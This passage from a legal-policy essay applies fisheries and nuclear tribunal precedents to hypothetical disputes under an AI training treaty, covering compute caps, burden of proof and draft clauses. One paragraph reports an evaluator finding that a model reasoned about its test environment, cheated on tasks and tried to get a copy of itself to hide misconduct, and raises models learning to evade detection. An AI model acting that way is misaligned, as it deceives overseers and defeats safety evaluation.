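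The choice of scoring method is partly a legal question about what "completing" a task means. State A could argue that a model that steals the answers has shown the kind of skill the treaty was meant to contain. State B could reply that the treaty is meant to measure ability to do the work. If the drafters borrowed METR's measure, State B has the better argument, because cheating counts as failure under METR's standard method. A court can settle that legal question without choosing between experts, much as the Tribunal found in 1999 that a dispute Japan called scientific also concerned points of law.

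### If the states agree about the danger

The first hypothetical dispute resembles the tuna cases. Both states accept that the model has passed 24 hours and that models of this kind are dangerous, and State B has stopped the main training run. But its company wants to do a series of smaller training runs on the model, which it says it needs to learn how to make the model safe. State A says the runs will also make the model more capable. The treaty does not mention test runs like these.

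State B's argument closely resembles Japan's defence of its experimental fishing. In both cases, the disputed activity is supposed to produce the evidence that would settle the dispute.

State A has a good case for some restraint. The parties agree that the threat is serious, so the remaining doubt is about how to respond, and the mild version of precaution is designed for this kind of doubt. Treves's argument about urgency also applies fairly well. If each test run takes two weeks and the panel needs four months to form, State B's company could finish about eight runs before the panel can act. Even if no single run is dangerous, together they might make the model considerably more capable.

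State A would have an even stronger case if the treaty banned all further training of a model that had passed the limit. It could then rely on a plain breach, as Shearer did when he pointed to Japan's fishing above its quota, and would hardly need to argue from precaution.

Without such a ban, a court that followed the tuna order would probably not stop the test runs altogether, because the Tribunal let Japan continue its experiments within its quota. State B could also argue that caution supports allowing the runs, since blocking safety research might leave everyone with a dangerous model that nobody understands. The court cannot tell which risk is larger, and limiting the runs is a reasonable response to both.

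### A cap on computing

The tuna order, with its last agreed quotas and its rule on experimental catches, is a fairly exact model for such a limit. For AI, the equivalent of the catch would be the computing power each state's developers use for training.

Suppose the parties last agreed that each state could use 100 units of computing a year. A company in State B wants to do a test run that uses 20 units. State B wants the run added to its allocation, for a total of 120, and State A wants no test run at all. Under an order like that of 1999, the run could go ahead but would count toward State B's 100 units, leaving 80 for all other training there that year. State A would also be limited to 100 units, because the Tribunal limited the applicants' fleets as well as Japan's.

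If State B had already used 90 units before the test run, it would finish the year 10 over its limit, and the court could deduct the excess from the following year's limit, leaving 90. The tuna order allowed for a similar adjustment, since the judges required the three countries to take account of the 1999 experimental catch when calculating their catches for 1999 and 2000, although they did not say exactly how.

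The Tribunal also ordered the parties to submit initial reports on their compliance by 6 October 1999, less than six weeks after the order, and authorised its President to request more information. A court dealing with computing would need reports much sooner and would have to specify what the states must measure, such as the number of chips in use and the hours they ran.

An order that capped total computing would also need to limit the size of each training run, as MIRI's draft does. Two catches of 40 tonnes do about as much damage to a fish stock as one catch of 80, but a developer that puts all 80 remaining units of computing into one model may produce something far more dangerous than a developer that trains 80 small ones.

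A fixed cap also preserves less than it seems to, because developers get a more capable model from the same 100 units as they find better methods. Capabilities would therefore keep rising even if everyone obeyed the cap. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such advances could make their own agreement less effective. An interim order lasting a few months would probably still work despite these advances, but a cap lasting years would not.

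If the states had never agreed on allocations, the court could use past averages, as the ICJ did in 1972 when it limited British and West German fishing off Iceland. But the AI industry has rapidly increased its use of computing, so a limit based on a five-year average would cut deeply into current training. The court would have to choose a more recent baseline and explain why.

### If the states dispute the danger

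In a dispute with facts like those of the MOX Plant case, an evaluator might have tested an early version of the model and obtained METR's three figures. State A would rely on 71 hours and ask for an immediate halt. State B would rely on 11.3 hours and deny that its company had come near the limit. It would also promise that, until the panel forms, the company will not release the model, will keep it on an isolated computer cluster and will give State A a summary of its tests.

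A court would probably refuse the halt. To grant it, the court would have to prefer one disputed estimate to another, and Wolfrum's objection would apply, since any applicant with a plausible figure could obtain a halt almost automatically. State A's evidence is more specific than Ireland's was, because it concerns a particular model and the exact quantity in the treaty. But Treves also wanted substantial evidence, and the evaluator has called none of the figures robust.

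The court could still require State B to hand over the full test records, and require both states to agree on a scoring method and repeat the tests together. These are the measures that "prudence and caution" best supports. They might also resolve the dispute, since much of the gap between 11.3 and 71 hours comes from how cheating is treated.

State A's strongest argument would be that the training run might end before the panel met, leaving its right to have the run halted of no use. The MOX plant, by contrast, would still be running when the panel met. State B would answer that its company can leave the finished model unused or delete it, but this holds only as long as nobody else has a copy. Because the company cannot recall a stolen model, the promise of isolation matters more than the promise not to release the model.

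A court could therefore turn the promises into binding measures, which would restrict State B much less than a halt. Such promises are realistic enough, since UA.News reports that Anthropic already trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make theft harder. But the court should check what each promise leaves out. Anthropic's six-week delay, for instance, did not cover smaller-scale internal research. The court would also need to know whether State B has laws that let it make its companies do what it has promised.

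State B might also question whether State A has standing to complain. Wolfrum doubted in 2001 that an obligation under a multilateral treaty automatically gives every other party a matching right. He was willing to assume that Ireland, which borders the Irish Sea, had a legally protected interest in it. A state on another continent, worried about a model that might endanger everyone equally, would find it harder to show an interest of its own.

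### Gradual harm and single thresholds

Treves's argument about a declining stock fits AI only if the danger also builds up gradually. If the danger appears suddenly at some level of capability, more training below that level does no harm, so a court that stops it would not prevent any harm. Above that level, the harm may come all at once. Druzin and colleagues take this possibility seriously, writing that, unlike with climate change, humanity "may have only one shot at getting this right".

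If harm begins suddenly at some threshold, waiting for proof is more dangerous, but proof is also harder to obtain. Fisheries scientists had decades of falling catches to study. Nobody has seen the kind of AI catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent, so nobody knows whether 24 hours is far too low or already too high. The number would be a compromise between governments, much like the tuna quotas. A court should enforce it because the states agreed on it, and should not claim that the danger begins at that number.

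### Secret evidence

In the tuna cases, both sides' scientists could study the same stock, but most of the evidence about an AI model belongs to its developer. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and that it understood the review to be about confidentiality. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. A court could hardly decide whether to halt a training run using evidence that one side's company had the power to block.

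Under Article IV of the draft treaty on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the treaty's agency would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. It would then give the other parties enough information to judge for themselves. This protects trade secrets, but it would also leave a state that suspects the agency of missing a violation with very little evidence to take to court.

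Druzin and colleagues mention one solution, from Judge Weeramantry's 1995 ICJ dissent in a dispute over French nuclear tests. He thought it logical to put the burden of proof on the party causing the threat, because that party may hold most of the information. That is the best argument for reversing the burden, and it is stronger for AI than it was for tuna. However, it supports reversing the burden only on facts that the developer knows and the applicant cannot find out. If neither side knows the facts, the developer would lose because it could not meet the burden.

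AI also raises a difficulty that no fisheries court has faced, because a model, unlike a fish, may behave differently when it knows it is being studied. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment, and it reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was so visible. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved less, because they might have learned to avoid detection, and that outsiders could not check this without deep access to a developer's internal systems. In that case, a clean test result would be weak evidence of safety, and a court could not give it as much weight as a good fish survey.

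### The cost of a wrong halt

Under the tuna order, Japan gave up some fish for about a year. A mistaken halt to AI training could cause much larger losses. Critics of precaution, whose views Druzin and colleagues set out, emphasise the benefits that regulation would delay. John McGinnis argues that these benefits are certain while experts do not agree that AI threatens human existence, so governments should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin think that precautionary rules respond to exaggerated fears and create needless barriers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued more generally that a strong precautionary principle paralyses governments, because regulation and inaction both carry risks.

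These are good arguments against imposing a permanent ban when the evidence is weak, but they matter less when the court is considering a pause of a few months in one training run. If the court orders a pause by mistake, the company loses time and money and then resumes. Anthropic's voluntary delay suggests that a large developer can survive a pause of at least six weeks, though Anthropic chose the timing itself and could move its engineers to other work. The damage from wrongly refusing a pause might be permanent, and even Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability.

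But if an applicant needs only to describe a catastrophe, this argument would justify stopping every training run, since any model might conceivably be the fatal one. Principle 15 avoids this by requiring a demonstrated threat and a cost-effective response. If isolation and joint testing would deal with most of the danger, a halt is hard to justify under that standard.

A halt may also fail to reduce the danger if others carry on, as fleets from outside the tuna convention did in 1999. If the leading AI developers outside the treaty kept training, a halt in State B might only change who trained the dangerous model first. The case for precaution is much stronger when the treaty covers nearly everyone who could train such a model.

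### Treaty wording

The phrase "prudence and caution" leaves a court to decide when a duty to halt begins, who has to prove what, what it may order in the meantime and how long the order should last. Drafters could settle each of these in a sentence or two. They could define the trigger like this:

> A Party shall suspend training a model when the designated evaluator's best estimate of the model's 50% time horizon exceeds 24 hours. The evaluator shall count a task as failed if the model broke the task's rules.

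On METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, training would continue, because the best estimate under this rule is 11.3 hours. If the drafters replaced "best estimate" with "upper end of the 95% interval", the figure would be 40 hours and training would stop. The stricter wording has the advantage of giving developers a reason to pay for better tests, because a narrower interval would often lower the upper end. Either version is far better than letting a court choose the rule after it has seen the results.

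A limit on computing would be easier to apply, because a developer knows roughly how much a run will use before it starts and the model's behavior cannot affect the measurement. But computing is only an indirect guide to danger, and MIRI chose its limits under what it calls "fundamental uncertainty". The amount of computing could determine which models the evaluator must test, and the time horizon could determine which ones must stop.

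Drafters also have to decide where to put the numerical limits. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the same website as *Article IV*, includes them in the main text to make the proposal feel concrete, although an agency could set them separately. Because measurement is changing quickly, putting them in an annex that the parties can amend by a two-thirds vote seems safer than requiring unanimity, which kept the tuna quotas from changing.

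The burden of proof needs express wording, because the ICJ held in the Pulp Mills case that precaution does not reverse it automatically:

> The Party that alleges a violation shall prove it. If the other Party withholds information that the evaluator needs, that Party shall prove that its model is below the limit.

This would follow Weeramantry's reasoning without shifting the burden in every case. A simpler clause could shift it whenever the evaluator has no robust estimate, but that would be broad. It would have stopped work on a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR did not consider significantly beyond the state of the art. The draft in *Article IV* is stricter still. A party that discovers a run above the limit must halt it and may resume only with the agency's approval, so in practice the developer has to persuade the agency.

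For the interim period, the treaty could provide:

> Until the arbitral panel can act, the court may order binding measures at the request of any Party if there is a credible possibility that a model will pass the limit. It may pause a training run, limit computing, require a Party to isolate a model, or examine confidential evidence through its own experts.

The words "any Party" would remove doubt about whether a distant state may complain. "Credible possibility" is Mensah's standard, and using it would mean the court need not decide whether harm must be likely or merely possible. Some governments will think it too low a standard for ordering a halt to training. They could require a likely breach before the court orders a pause and keep the lower standard for isolation and disclosure, so that more burdensome measures would require stronger evidence. The court could use its own experts to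 examine trade secrets without giving them to a rival state.

Finally, the drafters should say when a pause ends:

> A pause shall end after 90 days unless the court renews it on the basis of new evidence. The arbitral panel may modify or end it at any time.

A fixed date, which the tuna measures lacked, limits the harm from a mistake and gives both sides a reason to use the time for testing. The burden of proof also depends on what happens by default. If the pause ends unless the court renews it, State A has to return with better evidence. If the pause continues until the court lifts it, State B has to show that its model is safe enough, even though the treaty doesn't expressly shift the burden.
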